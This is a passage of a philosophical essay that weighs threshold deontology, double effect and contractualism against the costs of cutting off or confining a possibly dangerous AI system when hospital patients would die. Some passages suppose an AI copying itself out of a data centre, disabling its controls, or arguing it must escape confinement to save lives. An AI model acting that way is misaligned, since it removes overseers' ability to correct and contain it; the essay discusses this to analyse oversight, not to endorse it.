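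The usual form of this second view is threshold deontology, also called moderate deontology. Deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. Threshold deontologists add that such acts are wrong unless they would prevent a sufficiently large harm. On this view, a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to give organs to five others, but someone may kill one bystander if that is the only way to save millions of people from a bomb.

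On one version, the threshold for overriding a constraint is the same for every constraint. On the sliding-scale version, it rises with the seriousness of the wrong, so a lie takes less to justify than a killing. The sliding scale suits containment better, because cutting off a hospital's billing software is a much smaller wrong than cutting off its intensive care unit.

Suggested thresholds for killing vary widely. Cook (2017), in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, quotes the philosopher Thomas Nagel's example of fifty lives and argues that the threshold must be high, because a constraint that gives way easily is barely a constraint. A thousand lives is also a common figure in discussions of the subject.

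Alexander's *Deontology at the Threshold* describes the threshold as the number of lives at which concern for consequences takes over. No theory seems to supply a reason to set it at 1,000 rather than 900 or 2,000, and any choice has odd results for cases near the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 and a danger threatens 999 people. According to Alexander's objection, as the Stanford Encyclopedia reports it, it might then be permissible to pull one more person into danger, since killing the innocent person would become permissible and would save all 1,000. An official could do the same by connecting one more clinic to a threatened network.

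Cook responds to the charge that the thresholds are arbitrary by saying we can find them through a democratic appeal to people's commonsense moral intuitions. This would at least give a number that wasn't one philosopher's guess. But people's intuitions about a hospital might depend on how the case is described, and it isn't obvious that a majority's intuitions should determine how much protection a minority of patients receives.

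The clinic trick seems easier to deal with, because a threshold deontologist can refuse to count anyone whom officials put in danger in order to reach the threshold. Some vagueness about the number is also less damaging than it looks, since we can be sure that five lives are too few and a million are enough without being able to say exactly where the threshold falls. Officials would still need a definite figure for their rules, but they could choose one as they choose a speed limit, without believing that 70 miles per hour is fine and 71 is wrong.

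Alexander's other objection is more troubling. Once the danger passes the threshold, threshold deontology seems to treat the people whose deaths would save the others as "expendable resources". If the threshold were 1,000 lives, a patient would have strong protection against being killed to save 999 people but hardly any against being killed to save 1,000.

In *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, Johnson (2019) replies that the constraint still applies above the threshold, even though it is right to break it. Johnson compares Claudia, a rich entrepreneur who saves 10,000 people by giving away a million dollars, with Janik, who saves 10,001 people from a bomb by killing a bystander. Each saves 10,000 lives on balance, but we would admire Claudia for acting with pride and excitement and be horrified if Janik acted the same way.

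Johnson thinks Janik ought to feel what the philosopher Stephen de Wijze calls tragic-remorse, the remorse of someone who has knowingly harmed a person and would be right to do it again. Someone who didn't feel it would fail to respect the person who died, and reparations will often be owed too. Johnson thinks a constraint can keep some of its force in this way even when it is right to break it.

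This explains why we shouldn't treat the patients as expendable, but it does very little to protect them before the decision, because an operator can feel terrible and still cut off the ward. If the constraint still applies, it should also affect what the operator does, for example by requiring them to search longer for a way to spare the ward and to end the outage sooner.

Johnson also argues against absolutism on the grounds that respecting people includes letting them make a difference to our decisions. Johnson finds it insincere for an absolutist to say that the 10,001 people threatened by the bomb matter when no number of threatened people would change what the absolutist does.

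The absolutist can answer that the 10,001 make a difference whenever someone can save them without killing anybody. It would be odd to say that a doctor doesn't care about patients because she won't kill to get them organs. Still, it is hard to believe that an operator should let eight billion people die to avoid six deaths, and most threshold deontologists hold their view mainly because they cannot believe it.

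### The possible loss or the probable loss

Janik knows that the bomb is real, but operators responding to an AI alarm don't know whether the danger is real. They could compare the threshold with the number of people who would die if it were, or with the number the cut-off would save on average, given the probability that it is.

The choice makes a large difference. If the threshold is 1,000 lives saved for each patient killed, a full cut-off that kills six patients must save at least 6,000 people to be justified. The table assumes, as before, that a full cut-off removes 95% of the danger.

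| People threatened | Probability that the danger is real | Average number saved | If the possible loss counts | If the average counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 95 | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 10,000 | 90% | 8,550 | Permitted | Permitted |
| 8 billion | 1 in 100 million | 76 | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 8 billion | 1 in a million | 7,600 | Permitted | Permitted |
| 10^16 | 1 in a trillion | 9,500 | Permitted | Permitted |

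Using the possible loss permits everything in the table. It would permit a cut-off on any suspicion, however weak, if the suspected harm were bad enough. Nearly every story about a rogue AI system involves harm that bad, so the constraint would not protect patients in the cases where they most need it.

Using the average is a natural way to include probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes doing this by counting a killing as 1,000 times worse than letting someone die. The invented case earlier did something similar with a multiplier of ten. With multipliers of 50 and 1,000, the operators' thresholds are as follows.

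| How much worse killing is than letting die | Leave the region running below | Exempt the lanes between | Cut off everything above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse | 0.0125% | 0.0125% and 0.33% | 0.33% |
| 50 times | 0.6% | 0.6% and 17% | 17% |
| 1,000 times | 12.5% | 12.5% and 100% | Never |

An operator who accepts Nagel's figure of fifty would therefore keep the medical lanes open unless the danger was more than 17% likely. With a figure of 1,000, closing the lanes would be wrong even if the danger were certain, because it would save 1,500 more people but kill five more patients, or 300 saved for each patient killed. The full cut-off is permissible at 90% in the previous table only because that table leaves out the exemption.

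But averaging no longer protects patients once the possible loss is vast. In the last row of the earlier table, six people die because of a one-in-a-trillion danger, even though the operators treat killing as a thousand times worse than letting die. Anyone who counts 10^16 future lives can override any constraint of ordinary strength by citing a probability too small to measure.

One way to prevent this is to cap how much saving lives can count. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's illustration, saving any number of people is worth at most 100 points, and killing an innocent person subtracts 1,000. An act certain to kill an innocent person is then never permissible, but an act with up to a 10% risk of killing one may be acceptable if it saves enough people.

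With those numbers, however, the operators could do almost nothing. If the patients' deaths are independent, a cut-off with one expected death has about a 63% chance of killing somebody. Even the exemption would be forbidden, although all of humanity might die as a result. A higher ceiling would avoid that, but someone would have to choose it, and the choice could again be called arbitrary.

Some philosophers reject multiplying the stakes by their probability. Tenenbaum, in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, argues that people who can't know whether an act is in their power are choosing between different actions than they would be if they were certain, rather than facing a discounted version of the same choice. Janik can save a city by killing a bystander, but an operator whose alarm has a 1% chance of being right can only try to save people, by doing something that will very probably kill patients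 for nothing.

That difference seems important even when the average is favourable. In another passage that Cook quotes, Nagel would keep to absolute restrictions unless the case for breaking them is "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain".

The simplest way to respect this is to require a minimum probability as well as a large enough average benefit. But a single minimum for every case would work badly. If it were 10%, operators would have to spare six patients even when everyone alive had a 9% chance of dying, which would mean losing nearly 700 million lives on average.

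It makes more sense for the minimum probability required to act to rise with the harm that stopping the system would cause. A 1% chance of human extinction might justify cutting off one cloud region, but not turning off a continent's power and killing 100 million people. This fits Gruetzemacher's demand for very high confidence before the most destructive measures, which doesn't follow from comparing expected harms alone. Nobody has a precise schedule of minimums, but even a rough one would be better than letting an enormous number of possible deaths make up for almost no evidence.

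### Supreme emergency

The political philosopher Michael Walzer reaches a similar view about war in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He argues that armies must not deliberately attack civilians, even to win a just war sooner, except in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he takes from Winston Churchill. The danger must be imminent and of an extreme kind, such as the enslavement or massacre of a people.

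Walzer's main example is Britain's bombing of German cities. He thinks attacks on civilians may have been defensible in 1940 and 1941, when Britain had few allies and hardly any other way to strike at Germany, and a Nazi victory would have been far worse than an ordinary defeat. That justification no longer held once the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war and Germany was unlikely to win, but the bombing continued, and most of its victims died after that point.

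Both conditions are necessary. A country about to lose an ordinary border war faces an imminent danger, but it may not massacre civilians to avoid defeat. A country also may not massacre civilians because a terrible enemy might arise in fifty years.

The danger in the invented case isn't extreme enough. Ten thousand deaths would be a disaster, but countries survive disasters of that size and remain free. The danger from a system that might kill everyone, or take permanent control from humanity, clearly would be extreme enough, even counting only people now alive.

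Imminence is harder to judge. Suppose operators suspect that such a system is copying itself out of a data centre. The catastrophe might be years away, but a cut-off may work only within the next hour. On a strict reading, the danger wouldn't count as imminent until nobody could stop it.

Imminence matters because a close danger leaves little time to find another way out, and because there is usually good evidence that it is real. The first reason applies to the operators' last hour. If they wait, they will lose their alternatives just as surely as if the catastrophe were due tomorrow. So it seems reasonable to treat a harm as imminent when the last chance to prevent it is about to pass.

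But running out of time to stop a danger is no evidence that the danger is real. In 1940, the German army's existence was not in doubt. An operator who sees an unexplained burst of network traffic doesn't know whether there is a hostile system, whether it has copied itself, or whether the copies could do anything terrible. If a possible last chance were enough to make a supreme emergency, every alarm would be one, because any alarm could be the last chance to act.

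Suspicion alone therefore doesn't meet Walzer's test. The danger might meet it if the operators could see the system copying itself, had already caught it trying to disable its controls, and had good reason to think they would soon be unable to stop it. They still wouldn't have proof that the system would kill anyone, just as Churchill had no proof that Germany would win.

Failing the test doesn't automatically rule out the cut-off. Walzer designed it for people who intend to kill civilians, whereas the operators would much prefer all the patients to live. If that difference matters morally, an ordinary emergency might justify the cut-off.

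The test also supports ending an outage early. Walzer thinks Britain should have stopped bombing cities once it had other ways to resist, even though Germany was still dangerous. By the same reasoning, operators who cut off a hospital in a supreme emergency should reconnect it as soon as they have another way to hold the AI system back, without waiting for proof that its last copy is gone.

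## Whether bystanders are harmed, abandoned or used

The operators of the invented cloud region don't want any patient to die, and if one does die after they cut off a hospital's computers, it isn't obvious that they have killed the patient. Many philosophers think that whether a death is intended, and whether it counts as a killing, affects how much good an act must do to be justified. If they are right, one measure can be harder to justify than another that leads to the same number of deaths.

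Four cases show the differences.

- **Power cut.** A suspect model runs in a building that shares a power line with a hospital. Responders cut the line, the hospital's generator fails, and patients on ventilators die.
- **Withdrawal.** An AI company shuts down its own model because it may be dangerous. A hospital used the model to check doses, and patients die from errors it would have caught.
- **Seizure.** Responders need computing power to hunt for copies of a dangerous system. They take over a hospital's computers, and patients die without them.
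- **Confinement.** A company keeps a capable system locked away because it doesn't trust it. The system could have found treatments that would have saved patients.

Suppose that six patients die in each case and that each measure protects the same number of other people.

### Killing and letting die

Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, compared a tram driver with a judge. The driver's tram is out of control, and he can only steer it off a track with five men on it and onto a track with one. The judge faces a mob that will kill five hostages unless he frames an innocent man and has him executed. Either could save five people by causing one person's death, but most of us think the driver should steer towards the one man and are appalled at the idea of the judge framing anyone.

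Foot explains this by arguing that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. The driver will injure someone whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as possible. The judge would injure one man to help others. Similarly, a doctor with a scarce drug may give it to five patients who each need a fifth of it instead of one who needs it all, but may not kill someone to make a serum from the body.

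In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) imagines a passer-by at a trolley switch who can either let five people die or throw the switch and kill one. Thomson thinks she may throw it, although a surgeon may not cut up a healthy visitor to give his organs to five patients. If so, killing one person isn't always worse than letting five die.

Thomson's explanation is that the passer-by takes something that already threatens five people and makes it threaten one instead. The means she uses also don't violate the man's rights, whereas pushing him off a footbridge into the trolley's path would. In another of Thomson's cases, a ceiling is about to fall on five patients, and the only way to hold it up releases lethal fumes into a sixth patient's room. Thomson thinks it would plainly be wrong to save the five this way. But if fumes were already drifting towards the five from the building next door,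 she thinks it would be permissible to deflect them towards the one.

Containing the AI system by cutting the power is much more like the falling ceiling case than the trolley problem. The responders stop one danger by creating another, the loss of electricity, rather than by turning the system onto the hospital. It would be a trolley case if they diverted the system's attack from a national network to a small one that served a single clinic. Thomson's permission to redirect a threat therefore doesn't cover the power cut. The size of the danger might still justify it, as threshold deontologists believe, and Foot left that possibility open.

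Even the permission to redirect the trolley is controversial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Thomson changed her mind about it in 2008. She imagined that the passer-by could also turn the trolley onto herself. Few of us would do that, and Thomson concluded that we aren't entitled to make a stranger bear a sacrifice we would refuse to make ourselves. Fitzpatrick replied that morality can't demand so great a sacrifice from us, but that we still have strong reasons to reduce the number of deaths.

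It also matters who makes the decision. A government responder is like Thomson's passer-by, but the company that runs the dangerous model may be more like Foot's driver. If a model running on the company's own servers is about to kill 10,000 people, leaving it on may amount to killing them. The philosopher Warren Quinn describes a passenger who could stop a train before it crushes someone but lets it run because he wants to reach his destination. Quinn thinks the passenger kills that person. A company that left a dangerous model running to finish a profitable job would be in much the same position.

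That comparison no longer works once a copy has escaped and the company has lost control of it. The company is then more like a surgeon in another of Thomson's cases, who carelessly poisoned five patients. If they die, he will have killed them, but he still may not cut up a healthy visitor to save them.

The philosopher Jason Hanna's cases, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, suggest a middle position. Someone who has poisoned a teapot must warn the person about to drink from it, even if that means leaving five strangers to drown. But the poisoner may not drive over an unconscious person to deliver the warning, even if five people are about to drink. By the same reasoning, a company whose system has escaped must do more to stop it than a stranger would have to, but has no greater right to kill patients in the process.

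### Taking away someone's protection

Philosophers also disagree about whether cutting the power to a patient's ventilator counts as killing the patient. The patient dies of lung failure after the responders remove the machine's protection against it. Quinn and Jonathan Bennett count every such removal as doing harm, because the patient dies as a result of something the agent did. Samuel Rickless counts it as allowing harm. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland put it in a separate category, and think people should sacrifice more to avoid it than to avoid merely allowing harm, but less than to avoid doing harm.

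In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, McMahan argues that whether removing someone's protection kills them or lets them die depends partly on who provided it. In one of his cases, a person jumps from a burning building, and a firefighter puts a net underneath. If the jumper's enemy takes the net away, the enemy kills the jumper. If the firefighter moves the net to catch two other people, McMahan thinks the firefighter only lets the jumper die.

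Woollard's *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* sets out the test behind these judgments. Removing a protection counts as letting die only if the person removing it also provided it, and the protection either needs something more from that person or has not yet begun to work.

By this test, the responders in the power cut kill the patients, because someone else supplied the electricity and it was already running the ventilators. The company in the withdrawal case lets patients die, because it provided the dosage checks and its servers had to compute each one. If the hospital instead owned the software and ran it on its own machines, the protection would no longer depend on the company, and disabling it remotely would be killing.

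Many hospitals are probably in between, using a company's servers under a contract they have already paid for. Woollard thinks it matters whether the protection belongs to the victim, and a paid contract gives the hospital at least some claim to it. Withdrawing a service the hospital has paid for is therefore harder to justify than withdrawing a free trial.

The way the software stops also matters. If an insulin pump switches off, the patient's diabetes causes the harm. But if the pump freezes with the valve open and the patient dies of an overdose, stopping the software was an act of killing, regardless of who owns it.

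One objection to McMahan is that we call the enemy's act killing only because he is malicious. Woollard answers with the case of a private citizen who needs a net to save his wife from another fire. He lets the jumper die if he moves his own net, but he kills the jumper if he takes a net that belongs to the jumper, although his motive is the same. But letting someone die isn't always better than killing. Woollard adds that many people would call it murder if the man removed his own net only to protect its expensive frame from the heat. An AI company that ended a hospital's service overnight to save on electricity would deserve much the same reaction.

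The gallows is a harder case for McMahan. An innocent man stands on a trapdoor with a noose around his neck, and someone opens the trapdoor. That is clearly killing, but if the person who opens the trapdoor also owns it, McMahan's test may count the act as letting die. Rickless points out that nothing threatened the man until the trapdoor opened.

Quinn describes a man who usually lights his elderly neighbour's furnace but one day rushes off to save some friends, so the neighbour dies of cold. The man lets the neighbour die, but we would judge him much more harshly if he had first talked the neighbour into getting rid of the electric heater. An AI company could put patients in a similar position if it persuaded a hospital to scrap its old dosage system and stop training pharmacists to do the checks by hand. The patients would then depend on the company partly because of what the company had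 done.

### Side effects and means

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains the view that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of doing good when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. The usual illustration compares a bomber who destroys a weapons factory, knowing that civilians nearby will die, with one who bombs civilians so that their deaths will demoralise the enemy. Defenders of the doctrine think the first may be justified and the second isn't, even if the same number of people die.

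Traditional versions of the doctrine of double effect set four conditions for a harmful act to be permissible. The act must not be wrong in itself, the person must not intend the harm, the harm must not be the means to the good, and the good must be important enough to make up for the harm. Catholic versions ban intentionally killing the innocent altogether, but others allow it with a much stronger justification.

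As a rough test of whether a plan uses someone, Thomson suggests asking whether it would still work if that person vanished just before it began. The surgeon can't save the five without the visitor's body. The power cut would stop the AI system just as well if the hospital were empty, so the patients' deaths are a side effect. The same is true of the withdrawal and the confinement.

Foot notes that if the man on the track saved himself by clinging to the tunnel wall, the tram driver wouldn't get out and kill him with a crowbar. Likewise, responders who cut the power should be relieved if the hospital's generator starts. Plausible versions of the doctrine also require people to minimise the harm they foresee, and Walzer adds that they must accept some extra risk or give up some benefit to do so. If responders could have warned the hospital or checked its generator and didn't, they can't defend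 themselves by saying the deaths were unintended.

The seizure is harder to classify. The responders need the hospital's computers, which would be just as useful to them if the patients all moved elsewhere. Under double effect, the seizure therefore seems much like the power cut, although taking a hospital's equipment seems worse.

Rights explain the difference better. Thomson imagines that the passer-by can throw the switch only by using a nail file that belongs to the man on the side track. She is unsure, but is inclined to accept other people's view that the passer-by may use it. A hospital's claim to the computers that keep its patients alive is much stronger than anyone's claim to a nail file. The seizure also counts as killing on McMahan's test, because the responders take away a protection they never provided.

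Defenders would be using patients if they could block an AI system's attack on one hospital but let it continue because watching it would show them how to protect other hospitals. Since they do nothing to the patients, their choice is somewhat easier to justify under the distinction between doing and allowing harm. It is harder to justify under the doctrine of double effect, because their plan depends on the attack happening.

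Nye (2013), in *Objective Double Effect and the Avoidance of Narcissism*, gives a close medical parallel. A doctor withholds a drug from a patient to watch the disease kill her and learn how to cure five others. Most people think this is wrong, although it is acceptable to give a scarce drug to five patients instead of one.

Nye also worries that the rule against doing harm may reflect a concern for one's own moral purity. It would be odd if you were forbidden to push a man in front of a trolley but allowed to keep quiet while someone else sneaked up to push him. Nye thinks it would be just as odd if a robot did the pushing. So responders who would refuse to use a hospital as bait can't escape responsibility by leaving the choice to an automatic system.

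### The trouble with double effect

Supporters of double effect have to say what counts as part of the means. Foot describes cavers trapped behind a fat man stuck in the exit as the water rises. They have a stick of dynamite. Nobody would accept it if they said that they only wanted to blow him out of the way and that his death was a side effect. The defenders watching the hospital could similarly say that they wanted the data and not the deaths. Under Quinn's solution, which Nye finds promising, harm counts as part of the means if the plan involves people in something that in fact harms them.

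Thomson's loop case raises doubts about whether using someone matters so much. The side track curves back towards the five people, so a diverted trolley would still hit them if the one man's body didn't stop it. The passer-by now needs him there to save the five. But Thomson can't believe that an extra piece of track makes a major moral difference, and thinks the passer-by may still throw the switch.

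The doctrine can also seem too permissive. In one of Foot's cases, doctors could save five patients by making a gas, but this would release lethal fumes into the room of another patient, whom they can't move. His death wouldn't help them save the five, yet Foot thinks making the gas would be wrong. Nye says the same about driving over a person trapped on a road to reach five people who are drowning. The power cut resembles both cases, so calling the patient deaths it causes a side effect does very little to justify it.

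People's moral views may also influence what they call a side effect. In one example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, someone turns a trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a workman. Many people are inclined to say that this person intended the workman's death, but they are not inclined to say so if the trolley was turned to save five people. After a shutdown, officials who approved of it will probably call the deaths a side effect and critics will call them intended, so the label won't settle their disagreement.

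The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that intentions affect how we should judge someone's reasoning but don't usually make an otherwise permissible act wrong. Suppose a technician has excellent reasons to cut a hospital's cable but does it because he hates the hospital's director. He is a worse person than a colleague who would have done it to save lives, but it would be strange if his hatred meant the cable had to stay connected. Wołk (2025), in *Thomas M. Scanlon's Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, thinks Scanlon may overlook how useful the doctrine is in particular dilemmas, but considers his approach a workable alternative.

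Nye keeps the doctrine but drops intentions from it, so a benefit to some people counts for less whenever it comes at other people's expense. This version suits containment better because a reviewer can check in advance whether a plan depends on patients being in harm's way, but not what a technician will intend.

### Help from a confined system

Keeping a capable system confined is the easiest of the four cases to justify on either principle. The patients die of their diseases, and the company has taken nothing from them and doesn't need them to die. Even cancelling a planned release would probably count as letting die. McMahan describes a man who learns that his accountant is about to give away a tenth of his income to save people in a poor village, and phones to stop it. This counts as letting the villagers die, because the money was his and hadn't yet reached them.

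A government that forbids a willing company to release its system does what Matthew Hanser calls preventing people from being saved. Hanser thinks this is worse than merely allowing harm if the resources don't belong to the person who interferes. The government would therefore need a stronger reason to block the release than the company would need to withhold the system itself.

The harm to patients could still be enormous. About 170,000 people die in the world every day, and Bostrom gives those deaths great weight in a 2026 paper on when to develop superintelligence. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Considering only people who already exist, he finds that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting, partly because superintelligence might greatly extend their lives.

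Whether confining a system for a year is justified depends heavily on the assumptions. If the system could prevent every death, the delay would let about 62 million people die, or about 0.8% of everyone alive. It would therefore be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of the system killing everyone by more than about 0.8 percentage points. If the system could prevent only a tenth of deaths, the threshold would be about 0.08 points. Both thresholds are higher if we count years of life, as Bostrom does, because survivors might gain centuries, and lower if we count future generations.

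The surgery comparison also leaves out consent. A patient can accept a risky operation for herself, but releasing a dangerous system imposes the risk on everyone, including healthy young people who have much less to gain. Someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die will also think it worse to release a system that kills people than to withhold one that could have saved lives.

Under many of Bostrom's assumptions, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, rather than release the system immediately. The system would be confined during the pause, but researchers could still ask it for drug designs and test them in the ordinary way without connecting the system to anything.

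Anthropic faces a version of this problem in deciding how its models should respond to confinement. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks Claude not to resist legitimate human oversight by deceiving people, sabotaging work or escaping, even when resisting would be ethical and good. Anthropic acknowledges that the resulting losses may not be small, but accepts them because people can't yet check an AI system's motives and reasoning well enough to make an exception safe. Claude may still object openly or decline to take part.

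D'Alessandro gives some reasons to agree in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*. To trust a system that says it must escape to save patients, people would need to be confident that its moral rules were correct, that training had instilled them, and that it was applying them properly. D'Alessandro also notes that safety measures are usually reversible, while human extinction isn't. The confinement can be reversed, but not the deaths of patients who needed treatment this year. Reversibility is therefore a good reason to confine a system while people test it, but a weaker reason to stop testing and leave it confined.

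The table shows how the principles treat the four cases, using McMahan's test for the first column of verdicts.

| Case | Killing or letting die? | Are the deaths a means? | Where people disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power cut | Killing | No | Rickless would call it allowing harm |
| Withdrawal | Letting die | No | It is closer to killing if the hospital owns the software or has paid for it |
| Seizure | Killing | No | Double effect doesn't explain why it seems worse than the power cut |
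| Confinement | Letting die | No | A government ban needs more justification than a company's choice |

### Whether responders must choose the lesser evil

Even if the danger is great enough to justify cutting off the hospital, it is not clear that responders must do it. Thomson thinks the passer-by may turn the trolley but doesn't have to. The man on the side track never volunteered to die for the five, and the passer-by would be making that choice for him. Thomson suspects that turning the trolley wrongs the man, even though it is permissible, and that this is why nobody is required to do it.

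The philosopher Helen Frowe disagreed in a 2018 article, where she treats these cases as rescues. People ordinarily have a duty to rescue others unless the rescue would require too great a sacrifice from them or violate someone's rights. If there is a lesser-evil justification for turning the trolley, turning it doesn't violate the one man's rights in the way that would cancel the duty. Throwing a switch also requires fairly little sacrifice from the passer-by. Neither exception applies, so Frowe concludes that the passer-by must turn the trolley.

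The natural objection is that nobody has to inflict grave harm on an innocent person. A technician who cuts off a ward may have to live with having caused six deaths, and someone who can't bring herself to do it doesn't seem to be a bad person. Frowe can count that burden as part of what the rescue demands of her. It might excuse the technician from acting if the cut-off would save only a few more people than it killed. It is much harder to believe it would excuse her if thousands would otherwise die, just as the prospect of nightmares wouldn't excuse a lifeguard from pulling ashore a boat that held survivors among the dead.

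A defender of Thomson could answer that the technician may be refusing out of respect for the patients, whom she would be harming to protect other people, and not because of her own feelings. But the people threatened by the AI system deserve respect too, and if the justification for stopping it is good, her refusal would sacrifice many more people than it spares. Frowe's conclusion therefore seems right when the difference in harm is very large. In practice, an operator can usually let one reluctant technician step aside, as long as someone else is ready to act.

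Another view is that we have no duty to save the larger number of people just because there are more of them, even when saving them wouldn't require killing anyone. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe replied to Foot that a doctor who gives the whole supply of a scarce drug to one patient wrongs none of the five others, because the doctor didn't owe it to any of them and didn't waste it. Her argument doesn't justify an AI company in keeping its service running for six patients while its system kills thousands of strangers, because the strangers are asking the company not to let its own system kill them, rather than asking for its help.

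### Whether any of this should count

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, think these distinctions shouldn't matter in themselves. In *Killing and Starving to Death*, Rachels argues that letting people die is just as bad as killing them. In his best-known example, two men each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones arrives intending to do the same, but he finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him die, which seems no better than what Smith did.

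Quinn answers that the distinction concerns how much it takes to justify an act, and neither man has any justification. A police officer needs less reason than a neighbour to enter your home without permission, but an unjustified break-in by the police is at least as bad as one by a neighbour. In the same way, killing can be harder to justify than letting die, even if the two are equally terrible when unjustified.

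A more troubling objection comes from the victim's point of view. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* describes Maria, who will die unless she reaches a hospital quickly. If she passes an injured man, Wilfred, it is perhaps permissible for her to leave him to die and save herself. If Wilfred is instead stuck on a narrow bridge, most people think she must die rather than drive over him. But Wilfred would lose the same life either way and has no reason to prefer one death to the other. If the difference doesn't matter to him, it is hard to see why it should require Maria to die.

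The invented case strengthens this objection. If killing is fifty times worse than letting die, the danger must be at least 17% likely to justify closing the medical lanes when doing so kills the patients, but only 0.33% likely when it lets them die. If the danger is 5% likely, whether the operators may close the lanes could therefore depend on who owned the dosage software. Even McMahan ends his article by doubting that the way someone acts on a single occasion could matter more than a whole human life.

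*The Cost of Constraints* (2021) considers what onlookers should hope for when five murderers are each about to kill someone, and a sixth person, Protagonist, can stop them only by killing an innocent bystander. It argues that if killing the bystander would be wrong, onlookers should prefer the five murders to the one killing. Now suppose Protagonist kills the bystander anyway. It must matter enormously whether the five intended victims survive. But if the attempt fails, six people are dead, which is only one murder worse than the five murders onlookers were supposed to prefer. Since success is supposed to be worse than those five murders, it can be better than failure only by less than one murder, which is too small a difference when five lives are at stake.

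One reply is that we can think an act wrong and still prefer its outcome. That seems plausible when responders have cut the power to a hospital, since even people who think they shouldn't have done it will hope that it worked. But anyone who gives this reply has to explain why the responders should care more about avoiding a wrong than about producing the result that everyone has reason to hope for.

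The best answer to the consequentialist probably concerns who has a say over a person's life. Quinn argues that if others may kill you whenever they stand to gain more than you lose, your body belongs to the community rather than to you. *The Paradox of Deontology* (Bruns 2021) similarly defends constraints as an expression of the inviolability of persons, which gives their moral standing priority over what happens to them. Even if Wilfred doesn't care how he dies, he can care a great deal whether the people he lives among are allowed to drive over him when that would save more lives.

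This argument is strongest against the seizure, where responders take something that belongs to the hospital and its patients, and against using a hospital as bait. It is weaker against the withdrawal, because the patients' say over their own bodies doesn't usually extend to a company's servers. The power cut is in between. The responders don't take anything for their own use or need the patients to be there, so a multiplier of fifty seems too high, but the patients were safe until the responders acted.

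Consequentialists also have practical reasons to keep some of these distinctions. If responders could take over a hospital's computers whenever they calculated that the benefits outweighed the harms, hospitals would have reason to hide what they owned and to avoid sharing networks with anyone who might take it over. Responders would then know less about which machines they could safely cut off, and more patients would die in the next shutdown.

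## What the people harmed can object to, and what they are owed

A patient who dies because responders cut off her hospital did nothing to create the danger they were trying to stop. The responders can tell her family that more people would have died otherwise. Whether that answers her complaint depends on whether the responders are justified in adding up other people's losses and weighing the total against hers.

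### Whether the numbers count

Taurek (1977), in *Should the numbers count?*, argues that the numbers may not count. His example, which Lawlor recounts in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, is essentially Foot's choice between giving a scarce drug to five patients and giving it all to one, David. Taurek would toss a coin to give all six people the same chance. He points out that many people's minor headaches don't add up to a migraine for anyone. Likewise, if the five die, none of them loses more than one life.

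This view implies that the operators should toss a coin to decide between six patients and 10,000 strangers, and should do so even if the danger threatens everyone alive, which few people can believe.

Taurek also argues that David could keep the drug if he owned it, and that if David may put his own life first, a stranger may do the same on his behalf. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, rejects the second claim, because your permission to favour your own welfare doesn't give bystanders permission to favour it too. A patient may refuse to unplug her own ventilator to save 10,000 people, but that doesn't entitle an operator who has never met her to put her life ahead of theirs.

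Rejecting the coin doesn't explain why numbers matter, though. Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, argues that both sides are wrong to say that only their view treats people as equals, because "each counts for one" implies neither that more people count for more nor the opposite. *Numbers without aggregation* (2023) suggests that everyone with something at stake deserves an equal vote on whom to rescue, so the larger group wins if people vote for themselves. That works better for sharing out a drug than for cutting a hospital's power, because we don't usually think a majority can make killing permissible by voting for it.

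### Comparing one person's complaint with another's

Like Taurek, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon is suspicious of adding up harms across people, but he does not accept Taurek's proposal to flip a coin. In Scanlon's best-known case (quoted in Bertram 2006, *Philosophers and the World Cup*), equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station. Jones is receiving extremely painful shocks, and nobody can free him without interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him immediately, however many people are watching, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable.

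The case rests on contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if any principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. As Endörfer (2025) explains in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, people may object only on their own behalf, so a million small complaints never add up to a large one. It is also unreasonable to reject a principle that burdens you if every alternative would burden someone else much more.

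This protects a patient well from being sacrificed for other people's convenience. Responders should leave ten million people without streaming or online shopping for another day if that would save her life. It protects her less when other people would die, because Scanlon allows numbers to break ties. If one person will die under one option and two under the other, one death on each side balances, and the remaining person can object if her life makes no difference to the decision. Six patients would balance six of the 10,000, leaving another 9,994. Not all contractualists accept this argument. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, quotes Scanlon's later remark that he was "under no illusion" that he had solved the problem.

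Many harms fall between death and a missed football match in severity. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, would add up only harms that are close enough in size to the worst one at stake. A smaller harm is close enough if a person may save herself from it instead of saving a stranger from the larger one. You may use your own resources to avoid paraplegia while a stranger dies, so enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death. No number of headaches can, because you may not let a stranger die to avoid a headache.

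Voorhoeve cites a survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, in which 64% gave that pair of answers. Another 31% thought that neither harm could ever outweigh a death. These people had probably thought about the question more than most, so the figures are weak evidence of what the public thinks.

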